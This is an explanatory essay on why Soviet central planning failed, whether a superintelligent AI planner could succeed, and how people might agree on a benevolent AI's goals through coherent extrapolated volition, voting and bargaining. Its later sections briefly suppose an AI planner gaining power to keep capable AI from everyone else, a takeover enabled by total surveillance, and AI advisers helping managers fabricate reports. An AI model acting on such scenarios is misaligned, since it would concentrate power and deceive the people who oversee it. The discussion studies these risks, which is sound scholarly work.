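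Subordinates passed even trivial decisions upwards because any superior could overrule what they decided. In 1934 Stalin spent about 1,700 hours in official meetings. He once complained that the papers were piling up to his chest, and a few weeks later he scolded his colleagues for departing from his instructions about tractors.

Factories also traded with one another without permission, and one recorded deal involved a suitcase full of cigarettes. Planning mistakes were so common that managers often could not carry out their orders without these trades.

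### Who got the trucks

*Commissars and cars* (Lazarev and Gregory, 2003) tested what motivated Soviet leaders by studying how they allocated vehicles in 1933. Cars and trucks were scarce, the state sold them far too cheaply, and nearly every organisation wanted them. Most went to ministries and regions through quarterly plans, but anyone could also write directly to a three-member commission led by Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of the government. The study covers 557 of these requests, about 92% of the surviving civilian requests from that year. The commission granted at least one vehicle to 176 petitioners and nothing to the other 381.

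Lazarev and Gregory compared two explanations. If the leaders were planning the economy, they should have favoured petitions that promised the most output, especially those with economic arguments or a planner's support. If they were buying loyalty with gifts, they should have favoured people whose support they needed. Lazarev and Gregory used regressions to estimate how each feature of a petition affected its chances, holding the others constant.

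The gift explanation fitted much better. Petitioners did best if they were famous, had a top leader's backing, or signed with their own name instead of their organisation's, which suggested that they knew the people deciding. Neither a planner's support nor an economic argument helped, and an economic argument may have hurt. Openly pledging loyalty lowered their chances of success, perhaps because only outsiders needed to do it.

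| Petitioner | Share of vehicles requested | Share of vehicles granted |
|---|---|---|
| Communist Party bodies | 3.0% | 12.5% |
| Research institutions | 1.3% | 6.4% |
| Regional and local government | 35.6% | 20.5% |
| Transport and communications | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| Timber and small-scale industry | 10.4% | 2.7% |

The local governments in the table were mostly asking on behalf of local factories and municipal services.

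The statistical model identified about three quarters of the failures but under 60% of the successes. Lazarev and Gregory compare the process to a lottery that only some people may enter. They think this suited the leaders, because people would not have seen a truck as a favour if a rule had entitled them to it.

The researchers could not measure need directly because petitions did not say how many vehicles an organisation already had. Direct requests also accounted for only a minority of all vehicles. The researchers infer that the quarterly plans had the same bias, but they can't establish this from the data. Their companion study of those plans, *The Wheels of A Command Economy* (2002), describes users distorting information and political decrees overturning the plans, which is evidence of bargaining and disorder, though not necessarily of gifts.

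### Computers and the ministries

In the early 1960s Viktor Glushkov, who directed a cybernetics institute in Kiev, proposed a computer network for the whole Soviet economy, later known by its Russian initials, OGAS. A centre in Moscow would connect to as many as 200 regional centres, which would connect to as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. Planners would receive figures as production happened instead of waiting for paper reports.

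The historian Benjamin Peters recounts in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) how the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, considered Glushkov's network plan on 1 October 1970. The party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, were both absent. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, spoke against the plan. He said he had seen computers control lights and music on poultry farms so that the hens would lay more eggs, and suggested starting with modest uses like that. Peters thinks Garbuzov's real concern was that the Central Statistical Administration, a rival agency, would control the network. The Politburo approved more computer centres but put off connecting them. Ministries then built their own systems, many of which could not exchange data, and Glushkov's network had still not been built when he died in 1982.

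Peters contrasts this with the United States, where state funding and cooperation among researchers produced the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. In his phrase, the capitalists behaved like socialists and the socialists behaved like capitalists. His account of the meeting relies heavily on the recollections of Glushkov, who had reason to blame his opponents. Poor telephone lines and unreliable computers would also have hampered the network. A faster network would not have made managers report honestly either, since an accurate figure could still raise next year's target.

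Chile's Cybersyn was a smaller and shorter attempt to plan with computers. In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government invited Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, to help it run the industries it was nationalising. Factories sent figures by telex to Santiago, where a computer checked them for unusual changes. Beer took local knowledge more seriously than Soviet planners did, and his system gave managers time to fix a problem themselves before it alerted their superiors. During a truck owners' strike in October 1972, the government used the telex network to direct the few hundred trucks still available to it. This showed that fast messages help in an emergency, but running an economy for years is a much harder test. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could learn whether it would improve the economy.

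### What planners achieved

Central planning had some successes. Soviet output doubled between 1928 and 1937 and real investment quadrupled, according to figures cited by Gregory and Harrison. In 1942 and 1943, Soviet factories built more aircraft and tanks than Germany's, even though German armies had occupied much of the Soviet Union's industrial land. Allied aid helped, but it does not account for most of those weapons. Market economies also turned to planning during the war. The United States allocated steel, copper and aluminium by administrative order from 1943.

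Central planning suits wartime because a government can put a few goals above everything else and accept waste elsewhere. Soviet leaders did something similar in peacetime by favouring heavy industry and the military. Gregory and Harrison note that priorities had to be few to be effective. No official can rank the millions of goals in a consumer economy.

The drive for early growth also contributed to the famine of 1932–33, which killed between 5.5 and 6.5 million people. Stalin held down consumption to pay for investment and forced peasants onto collective farms, where harvests per acre collapsed while the state took a larger share. The growth figures show that a dictatorship can move resources into factories quickly, but not that it used them well. Growth after the Second World War was disappointing for a country that invested so much.

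### Three causes of failure

Planners lacked knowledge, managers had bad incentives, and officials competed politically for resources. Each problem could do damage without the others. Even honest managers would have had no meaningful price for steel. Better statistics would not have stopped managers from hiding spare capacity. Even with good data and obedient factories, party leaders could have given their only spare truck to a loyal party secretary instead of a timber mill.

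The vehicle study is a rare case where the effects of politics can be separated from those of missing knowledge, because the leaders ignored information they already had. Many petitions explained in detail how trucks would help production. Molotov's transport adviser usually underlined the petitioner's name and the number requested, and did not pass most of the rest on to the commission.

Most historians would accept that all three causes mattered, but they disagree about how much each one mattered, and nobody has measured this for the economy as a whole. Boettke and colleagues treat the lack of real prices as the most important cause. Gregory and Harrison describe Stalin's government as indifferent to calculation and give more attention to incentives, discretion and broken commitments. Robert Allen, in *Farm to Factory* (2003), judges the early growth more favourably and blames much of the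 later slowdown on poor investment decisions.

Historians also disagree about how much depended on Stalin. According to a review published by the Independent Institute, Gregory blames the command system and thinks any leader who rose to the top would have had to rule in much the same way. Later history supports only part of this, because shortages and plan bargaining outlasted Stalin, but mass terror did not, and his successors partly restored collective rule.

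Competition inside the state also did some good, because regional leaders who haggled over grain quotas were protecting the people who had to meet them. Gregory and Harrison point out that the head of the Ukrainian party, unlike other regional leaders, did not fight for lower quotas before the famine, and they link this to the millions of deaths there.

Soviet leaders recognised the flaws of their system almost at once. Their first serious experiment with decentralisation began in 1932 and soon failed, as did later reforms. Missing knowledge and bad incentives explain why the economy worked badly, but not why leaders who knew this were unable to change it. The reforms failed partly because decentralisation needs stable rules, and officials at every level owed much of their power to being able to override the rules.

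## Could a superintelligent planner succeed where earlier planners failed?

Oskar Lange came to believe that electronic computers had settled his old argument with Mises and Hayek. Dapprich and Greenwood (2024), in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, quote a 1967 essay in which he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". Computers in Lange's day could only process the figures that factories reported. A superintelligent planner could also read every invoice, watch every production line and talk to every customer. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, suggest that AGI might remove the computational limit on planning, so that societies could allocate resources by need and citizens could vote on options drawn up by AI tools.

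The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the most careful case for central control, although they are worried about it. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, they ask who would make economic decisions if AI could do all the cognitive work that people do. They expect many more decisions to move to the centre, and they use a model of bargaining inside a firm to explain why.

### A headquarters and two managers

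The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run a small chain of cafés. Either headquarters owns both cafés, or each manager owns one. Contracts are incomplete, meaning they can't specify everything a manager should do, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. The managers therefore choose how much effort to make, knowing that everyone will bargain over the income later. A manager who expects to keep more of that income will try harder. Ownership matters because it changes what each party would get if bargaining failed.

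The parties divide the income by a rule called the Shapley value. Suppose the parties arrive at work in a random order and each receives whatever their arrival adds to the total. A party's Shapley value is the average of what it would receive over all possible orders. In the model, the managers can't produce anything jointly without headquarters, so in the half of the orders where a given manager arrives before headquarters, that manager adds only what he or she can make alone. In a sixth of the orders, the manager finds only headquarters there, and in the remaining third, the manager arrives last.

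The answer then depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, measures how much more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of that effort's value that a manager who owned a café could achieve without headquarters.

Take the value of a little extra effort by a manager working with headquarters and one café as 1. If headquarters owns both cafés, the sixth of orders in which the manager joins headquarters alone contributes λ/6 to the manager's reward, and the half in which the manager works alone contributes nothing. If the manager owns a café, those orders contribute 1/6 and α/2. The remaining third is the same either way. Managers therefore have more reason to try hard under central ownership when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, or:

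λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has more reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this condition holds. If managers can achieve a fifth as much alone, α is 0.2 and λ has to exceed 1.6.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's objection. Suppose a café is useless without its manager's knowledge of the area, and the manager can't pass that knowledge on. When headquarters is working with only one manager, owning a second café no longer helps it, so central ownership gives it no extra reason to make an effort. Central ownership still takes away what the managers could earn alone, so decentralised ownership is always better in this case.

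AI changes this result if it can capture what the manager knows. Once, only a shopkeeper might have known how loyal a customer was to peppermint ice cream, but a retailer can now find this in its sales data. When headquarters can own such knowledge along with the café, the first condition applies again. AI could also let headquarters share its expertise with local managers, which might shift some decisions to them.

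### How much the centre can handle

Headquarters might have all the information and still be unable to think about it all. To represent this, the model has N managers, each with one set of assets, and a headquarters that can process only K of those sets at a time. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better when:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten managers and α at 0.2, a headquarters that can process two sets of assets needs λ to be above about 6.2. The threshold falls to about 2.5 if the headquarters can process five sets, and to about 1.24 if it can process all ten, in which case coordination would need to make managers' efforts only about a quarter more valuable.

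These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership might also win below the threshold, for instance if headquarters' own effort is especially productive. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ for any real industry.

The threshold depends mainly on the ratio of N to K, and AI could raise both. If headquarters could process 2,000 sets of assets instead of two, but the number needing coordination rose from ten to 10,000, the threshold would still be about 6. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig briefly mention this possibility, in which machines would create more of the contingencies that other machines have to deal with. They call it a "red queen" scenario, after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place.

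A café chain also differs from a whole economy because it buys ovens and sells coffee at prices that depend on what other people will pay. The model takes the value of output as given, so it doesn't address Mises's question of how to value steel when nobody buys or sells it. It gives a good reason to expect larger firms, but a weaker one to expect a single firm to replace all the others.

### Evidence from shops and simulations

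Some retailers moved decisions from shops to headquarters long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields, an American chain of cookie shops, began using a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991 it had a system that generated each store's restocking orders, and managers at headquarters decided what each store would sell.

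Large retailers have also taken business from small ones. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. The four-firm concentration ratio in retail, the share of sales made by the four largest firms, rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have tended to grow larger.

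All of this fits the model, but mergers and cheap imports could have produced similar figures. Market share also doesn't show who makes decisions inside a firm. A more direct test is whether firms that adopt AI take decisions away from local managers, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave that for future research. Walmart also plans inside a market, so its suppliers can sell to somebody else and its customers can shop elsewhere if the plan is bad.

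Nobody can test a superintelligent planner on a real economy, but researchers can simulate simpler planners. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with a market of 140 firms in fifteen invented economies, each with 150 industries. Each system received a score combining eleven kinds of failure, including unmet needs, inequality and corruption, with lower scores being better. The planner averaged about 0.10 and the market about 0.31, and the planner did better in all fifteen economies. But Fernández Salguero explains that the design favours the planner, which has information about the inputs every industry needs, while the firms do not use this information. In a typical simulated economy, about 41% of industries have no firms. The program also sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero. The results show that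 the software works, but they provide very little evidence about planning.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons some decisions might stay local. Rare situations provide little data to learn from, and a spacecraft on Mars can't wait several minutes for instructions. People may insist on human judges, and competition law may block a merger however efficient it would be. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical obstacles to centralization to affect a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. The legal obstacles will last only while somebody is strong enough to enforce them against the firms that want to merge.

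### Working out the plan

Even a planner with perfect information would have to calculate what to produce. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi 2012) estimates how long this would take. It starts from linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich pioneered. The planner gives each product a weight representing its value, lists the available resources and production methods, and searches for the combination of products with the highest total value.

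The calculation also produces "shadow prices", which measure how much more value the economy could produce with one more unit of a resource. With shadow prices for steel and labour, the planner could choose a route for Mises's railway. But the shadow prices depend on the weights, so if the planner misjudges what things are worth, the shadow prices will be wrong too.

With the best general method Shalizi knew of, the number of steps needed to compute a plan grows roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of quantities the planner has to choose. In 1983 the Soviet Union made about 12 million products, and Shalizi generously allowed a computer one second for a problem of that size. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same coat in two cities as two products. With 1,000 locations, the calculation would take 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, times as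 long, which is roughly a thousand years.

Progress since 2012 has weakened this argument. The largest supercomputers now perform about ten million times as many operations per second as a desktop computer did then. If their processors could divide the work perfectly, a calculation that would have taken the desktop a thousand years would take about an hour. The work is hard to divide, however, because nearly every part of an economy depends on others. Mathematicians have also found methods that in theory need fewer additional steps as the problem grows, though the fastest of these are not yet practical.

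A more detailed plan would again take too long to compute. If the plan distinguished a million combinations of place and date instead of a thousand places, Shalizi's formula would give 10²¹ seconds, and even the perfectly efficient supercomputer would need about three million years. Fixed costs make planning harder still. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs almost as much with ten passengers as with a hundred, and no general method can reliably find the best plan for a large economy full of such costs. Markets also handle fixed costs badly, because these costs tend to produce monopolies. A planner would only have to do better than real markets, and nobody knows how hard that is.

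The computer scientist Paul Cockshott has argued that planning is already manageable. Shalizi replies in a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), that Cockshott's method solves an easier problem than choosing between methods of production. The method starts with a list of goods to make and one fixed way of making each, then adds up the resources required. Gosplan's material balances were the same kind of calculation, and modern computers can do it for millions of products.

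A planner could save time by dividing the economy among separate processors, which would then have to coordinate. Shalizi points out that each processor would be much like a firm, and that if they coordinated by exchanging goods at agreed prices, the result would be a market. A superintelligence might therefore decide that the best way to run an economy is to leave much of it to trade.

Shalizi describes the difficulties of calculation as a matter of scale, not principle. Better algorithms and more computing power can therefore reduce them.

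Choosing the weights is harder to automate. A firm can aim for profit, but the planners of a whole economy would set the prices that determine what counts as profit. No person could think of sensible weights for 12 billion combinations of product and place. Citizens could vote on a summary, but officials would still have to fill in the details, and each detail would favour somebody. Shalizi expects officials to settle these details through bargaining and favouritism, much as Soviet officials did. A superintelligence could learn what each person wanted and fill in the details consistently, but someone would still have to tell it how much each person's wishes should count.

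Planners could get around this by keeping shops and money while planning production. Lange proposed something similar, and Dapprich and Greenwood point out that some recent socialist proposals include this too. People's purchases would then provide the weights. But a person with ten times as much money would have about ten times as much influence on the plan, so people would argue over incomes instead of weights.

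Shalizi also considers a world where everyone has all they want. If people's wants are limited and machines can satisfy them all, every shadow price falls to zero and people can take what they like. Shalizi sees no contradiction in this, although it seems to require either complete automation or plenty of volunteers. It could work for food and medicine, but not for positional goods.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

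Shalizi's calculation assumes that the planner already knows every production method. Boettke and Candela (2023) object to that assumption in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*. They argue that faster computers cannot replace competition, because much of the knowledge an economy uses arises only when people compete and trade with their own property.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, among others, illustrates this with the Walkman. Sony's market research found no demand for a portable tape player that couldn't record. Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched it anyway in 1979, over his colleagues' objections. The essay argues that no amount of data about what consumers said they wanted would have led to the Walkman, since people wanted one partly because it existed.

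The Walkman example is only partly an argument for markets, because Morita overruled his own company to make it, which was a centralised decision. But Sony could try the idea without permission from its competitors or a ministry, and sales then showed that Morita was right. A planner could get similar evidence about demand by making a few thousand of every promising invention and seeing who wanted them, and a superintelligent planner could run far more of these trials than any company.

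The freedom to try new ideas would be harder for a planner to imitate. If the planner owned all the factories and thought an idea was hopeless, the inventor would have nobody else to ask. The planner could guard against its own mistakes by giving people resources for projects it expected to fail, but it would have to give up control over those resources.

Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that abolishing the market removes the entrepreneurs who drive it, and that no AI or careful social planning could recreate them. This seems too strong, since an AI system with a budget could look for opportunities as an entrepreneur does. But a thousand copies of the planner would probably share its blind spots. A planner that instead created a thousand systems with different views, their own budgets and permission to ignore it would have rebuilt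 much of a market.

Cosmos Institute also argues that some existing knowledge cannot reach a central planner. It describes a bank manager who senses during a meeting that something is wrong with a borrower's request. She draws on years of experience in the community, and her own reputation is at stake. A recording might miss what matters, because someone had to decide in advance what to record.

The essay acknowledges that the philosopher Michael Polanyi once said much the same about driving, and that cars now drive themselves, but it replies that driving is simpler than understanding people. Driving may be simpler, but that is a weak reason to think AI will never understand people. The bank also needs only a machine that makes fewer bad loans, whether or not it experiences the meeting as the manager does. The bank could test this by comparing how many borrowers repay.

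A planner that learned everything people know might leave them with less reason to learn. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model people who can either make an effort to learn or rely on an AI's recommendations. If the recommendations are accurate enough and people readily cut back their effort, the general knowledge that depends on human learning can eventually disappear. A superintelligence might be able to replace that knowledge by doing its own research, but if it relied on human discoveries, it would be reducing the number it could learn from.

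### When everyone else has AI too

If AI is widely available, the people and firms in a superintelligent planner's plan will use it too. Comparisons with Gosplan usually overlook this and assume that only the planner has become more capable. *The political economy of complexity* (Moreno-Casas, Espinosa and Wang, 2022) includes self-reference and reflexivity among the problems of computerised planning. The planner is part of the economy it is trying to predict, and people respond to its predictions.

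A simple game shows why intelligence might not be enough. Suppose a firm hides spare stock in one of two warehouses, and the planner has time to inspect only one. If the firm follows a pattern, a clever planner will discover it. But if the firm chooses by tossing a coin and leaves no clues, the planner will find the stock half the time, however intelligent it is. To find it every time, the planner would need a second inspector.

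Soviet managers had to work out for themselves how to mislead planners. A good AI adviser could show any manager which false report would lead to the easiest target, then produce a full set of accounts to match. The planner could respond by checking those accounts against the records of suppliers and customers, or by putting sensors in the factory. The outcome would depend on how much better the planner's AI was than the firms', and on whether the planner had sources of information that the firms could not corrupt. In a small honesty test by Fernández Salguero, simulated firms lost by exaggerating, but the test covered only one kind of exaggeration and one set of penalties.

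The AI that people and organizations use would help the planner when they had no reason to mislead it. A household's AI could describe the family's needs in detail, and a factory's could report a broken machine within seconds. Where interests conflict, however, widespread AI would make planning harder.

The planner could also prevent everyone else from having capable AI. It might then predict them very well, but only because it had first gained enough power to keep AI from them.

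### Which causes of failure would remain

Of the problems Soviet planners faced, superintelligence could help most with their lack of knowledge. A capable enough system could measure what factories were doing, discover much of what local managers knew, calculate usable shadow prices and run experiments to learn more. It would still make mistakes, and without independent firms, nobody could prove it wrong by succeeding at something it had rejected.

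Greater intelligence alone would not fix bad incentives, because smarter managers with their own aims would be better at hiding spare capacity. If AI systems aligned with the planner ran the factories, they would have no reason to hide it. The ratchet effect would also disappear, since a higher target next year would not cost anyone a bonus. This solution depends more on alignment than on intelligence, and it works only where AI systems have replaced the people whose interests differ from the planner's.

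Neither improvement would stop people from competing politically over the plan. Molotov's commission already had information about how trucks would help production and mostly ignored it. The economist Daron Acemoglu similarly argues in a 2023 article for Project Syndicate that the famine in Ukraine in the early 1930s did not result from a failure to calculate the right allocation. Stalin had enough information, and he used it to take as much grain as possible. Historians still disagree about his intentions, but a better planning system under his command could have found hidden grain sooner.

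Control over a more capable planner would also be more valuable. Soviet ministers fought over a system that often failed to carry out its orders. If the system had reliably carried them out, whoever chose its weights would have had far more power.

The café model shows how people could lose bargaining power even if output did not fall. Suppose two cafés earn $240,000 a year when everyone takes part. If each manager owns a café, a manager could earn $24,000 alone or $96,000 together with headquarters, and each manager's share under the Shapley value is $76,000. If headquarters owns both cafés instead, neither a manager nor headquarters can earn anything alone, but headquarters and one manager can earn $120,000 together. Each manager's share then falls to $60,000. If AI then allows headquarters to run both cafés just as well without the managers, their share falls to zero, even though the cafés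 still earn $240,000.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that this kind of change could spread from the economy to politics. Firms that control more wealth can lobby more effectively, and companies whose AI answers people's questions can influence what the public hears. They leave open whether smaller rewards for education would lead people to invest less in it and become less able to take part in democracy. They think the political effects will depend on whether those in control are accountable.

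Proving that central planning is inefficient would not prevent someone from seizing power. Drago and Laine argue in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* (2025) that a planner would need "a camera on every corner, a microphone on every person" to collect the knowledge that markets use, and that such a system would invite dictatorship. They add that somebody could take over the world without being able to run it well, just as many governments badly mismanage the territory they control. A ruler could use the cameras and microphones to find opponents, even if they might never yield a good economic plan.

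Acemoglu thinks the companies that build AI are already centralising information, even without a government planner. He argues that governments may now need to regulate these companies to keep knowledge and decisions dispersed, although admirers of Hayek have often used Hayek's work to argue against regulation.

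## How would people who disagree settle what a benevolent system should do?

Even if everyone wanted a superintelligent planner to be benevolent, they would disagree about what benevolence requires. They could ask the system to work out a common answer, or they could bargain over its goals and give it the ones they agree on.

### What humanity would want on reflection

The most ambitious plan for finding a common answer is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explains it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knew this would not just hand him box A. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition", meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B.

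CEV applies the same reasoning to all of humanity and to much harder questions. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wished to be, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act only where these improved versions of people agreed. In a later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky gives the example of people who all want to stay alive but disagree about pizza toppings. The system should keep them alive and let them choose their own toppings.

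Yudkowsky wanted the system to weigh how strong and settled people's wishes were, rather than take a simple majority vote. A strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60%. He also thought it should take less agreement to stop the system from doing something than to make it act. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the system should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

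Coherent extrapolated volition counts everyone alive, including small children and tribes who have never heard of AI. Animals get protection only if enough people would care about them on reflection. Yudkowsky defends counting everyone mainly as a simple line that people could accept without a fight. A reader's comment below the Arbital article objects that equal weight for everyone would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator, so it seems an odd way to keep the peace with them. The system can't settle this argument, because its answer would depend on whom it consulted. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue more generally in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that people can't leave every hard decision to aligned superintelligence, since some will come up before it is available.

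Yudkowsky also worried about what humanity might turn out to want. If 80% of people would still be selfish after that reflection, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, and the system would let them. He refused to add a bill of rights to prevent this, because he expected to get at least three out of every ten rights wrong. Instead, he suggested that a "Last Judge" might review the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the system.

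His later account adds a veto for the people who helped to build the system. The AI would predict whether they would, on reflection, find humanity's choice intolerable, giving more weight to those who had contributed more. If so, it would repeat the calculation without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. A second veto would shut the system down. The veto might protect a minority from a cruel majority, but it also gives the builders a power that nobody else has.

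Yudkowsky had already changed his mind about parts of the 2004 essay when he published it, and he called it obsolete. He now considers CEV far too difficult for a first attempt at superintelligence. He thinks a project might agree on it as the goal of its second AI, after a more limited system has removed the immediate danger.

Nobody knows how much people would agree after such long reflection. Yudkowsky expected hatreds to cancel out, because each side hates the other, while the wishes of people like Gandhi, who loved everyone, would add up. Forethought is more doubtful. It argues that people now agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose, and that people who start with similar values could end up far apart after long reflection. Even if they all came to believe that only happiness matters, they could disagree about which experiences are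 the happiest. Nearly everyone would probably still want to avoid being killed, but they would be much less likely to agree on what to do with a galaxy.

### Majorities that go round in circles

Suppose three people have to decide what a superintelligence should do with Mars. It could preserve the planet, settle it, or dismantle it to build computers. Ana wants to preserve Mars, but would rather settle it than dismantle it. Ben wants to settle it, and thinks preserving it would be the most wasteful option. Chloe wants to dismantle it, but would rather preserve it than settle it, because she could still hope to dismantle it later.

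Ana and Chloe prefer preserving Mars to settling it. Ana and Ben prefer settling it to dismantling it. Ben and Chloe prefer dismantling it to preserving it. Whatever the system does, two of the three would rather it did something else. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it. If the group votes on two options at a time, the person who sets the order can choose the winner. For example, if the group first votes between preserving and settling Mars, preserving wins but then loses to dismantling.

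In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting methods have related problems. Suppose a rule must turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking without cycles. Arrow added three conditions that seem reasonable:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
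- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow's theorem proves that no rule can meet all these requirements, so even a more intelligent system couldn't find one. But a system can avoid the problem if people's disagreements are limited, or if it gives up one of the requirements.

Majority voting works well when the options lie along a line and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite. If the only question were how much of Mars to settle, the middle voter's favourite amount would beat any other. But disagreements about what a superintelligence should do will often have more than one dimension.

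CEV doesn't require a complete ranking. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes Yudkowsky explaining that the AI should act only on the coherent parts of people's wishes and otherwise keep their options open. This works for pizza, but on Mars, keeping options open means preserving the planet, which is Ana's first choice and Ben's last.

CEV also takes into account how strongly people feel, which the rankings in Arrow's theorem leave out. For example, a system could have each person score the options from 0 to 10 and choose the option with the highest total.

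| | Preserve | Settle | Dismantle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Chloe | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 19 | 11 |
| Total if Chloe's scores count double | 20 | 19 | 21 |

Settling Mars wins, and the cycle is gone. But if Chloe feels everything twice as intensely as the others and the system doubles her scores, dismantling wins. A brain scan might reveal how intensely she feels, but it couldn't show whether people with stronger feelings deserve more influence. Somebody would have to decide that before the system could add up the scores.

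### Bargaining from unequal positions

People who can't agree on a fair rule may still be able to make a deal. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for two parties who will each fall back on some known outcome if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. It doesn't require anyone to compare one side's feelings with the other's, because doubling the scale used to measure one side's gains doubles every product and leaves the best deal unchanged.

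Suppose two factions are dividing 100 units of influence over an AI's goals, and each values every unit equally. If both would get nothing without a deal, they split the influence 50–50. If the first would get 40 units without a deal and the second would get 10, a deal adds the other 50 units, which they share equally, so the first gets 65 and the second gets 35. The first faction gets more because it would have more without a deal, even if its values are no wiser or more popular.

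Real negotiators don't always follow Nash's formula, but if companies and governments bargain over the goals of a superintelligence, the result will still partly reflect the data centres, money and weapons they already have. People with nothing to withhold would depend on one of the negotiators caring about them. A system could then carry out the agreed goal perfectly and still preserve the inequalities that existed when the parties signed.

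The designers could instead choose an imaginary fallback that ignores existing power. Bostrom suggested a "parliament" in which delegates for different moral views bargain. In the original version, if the delegates failed to agree, each would have a chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV, noticed that this seemingly fair rule gives enormous power to people who want to hurt others.

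Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. If a dictator is then chosen at random, an ordinary person has a 99% chance of a future worth +1 and a 1% chance of one worth −100. The average is −0.01, slightly worse than getting nothing, so ordinary people would do better to give the 1% everything in exchange for a promise not to create the hell. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this problem rules out a random dictator as the fallback. He wrote that anyone who might overlook it, possibly including himself, could not be relied on to implement CEV.

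### Trade between moral views

Bargaining can also help people with very different values, because they often care about different issues. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals, and Paul gives 10% of his income to fight poverty. Victoria offers to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul stops eating meat. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he accepts because giving up meat is a small sacrifice that lets him do more for the poor. They both think the deal makes the world better.

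People with opposing moral views can still benefit from trading with each other. Ord describes a woman who plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and a colleague who plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Their gifts would roughly cancel out. If both give the money to Oxfam instead, neither side of the gun debate gains an advantage, and a cause they both support gets $2,000. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, argues that campaigners for and against abortion could make similar trades.

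Some disputes can't be settled by giving each person a share. Two people might achieve more by working together, but each would rather work alone than join the other's project. Ord suggests that they flip a coin, or that the person whose project they choose pays the other. A random draw might also settle what to do with Mars, if Ana, Ben and Chloe would all rather take a one-in-three chance of getting their way than fight.

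Forethought imagines such trades on a cosmic scale. If most people want a familiar kind of utopia and a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority could take the other galaxies within reach. Both might get almost everything they want. Groups could also share the same resources. For example, if one group values pleasure and another values wisdom, they could create a society that is both blissful and wise. But some groups have little to offer each other. Two religions that each want the whole universe to worship their own god can only divide it. A majority could also block trades by banning something that it barely cares about but a minority values greatly.

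Moral trade is still rare in practice. During the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites helped people in different states to swap votes. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to cancel out donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity, but it closed before making any trades.

Ord considers trust the main obstacle. Paul has to believe that Victoria is giving the money, which he can check by asking for receipts. He also has to believe that she wouldn't have given it anyway, which is much harder to check. The same problem arises in the gun example, where a person might plan a donation just so they can receive something for cancelling it.

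People who disagree could also threaten each other. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. If he refuses and she follows through, the animals suffer. If he gives in, he has fewer resources for what he values. Either outcome is worse by his values than if Alice didn't exist.

Under Nash's formula, a faction can gain by making threats. Suppose the stronger faction finds a way to destroy the weaker one's fallback of 10 units, but doing so would reduce its own fallback from 40 units to 35. If the threat is credible, the stronger faction can demand 67.5 units instead of 65. The weaker faction then loses 2.5 units, even though the stronger one never has to carry out the threat.

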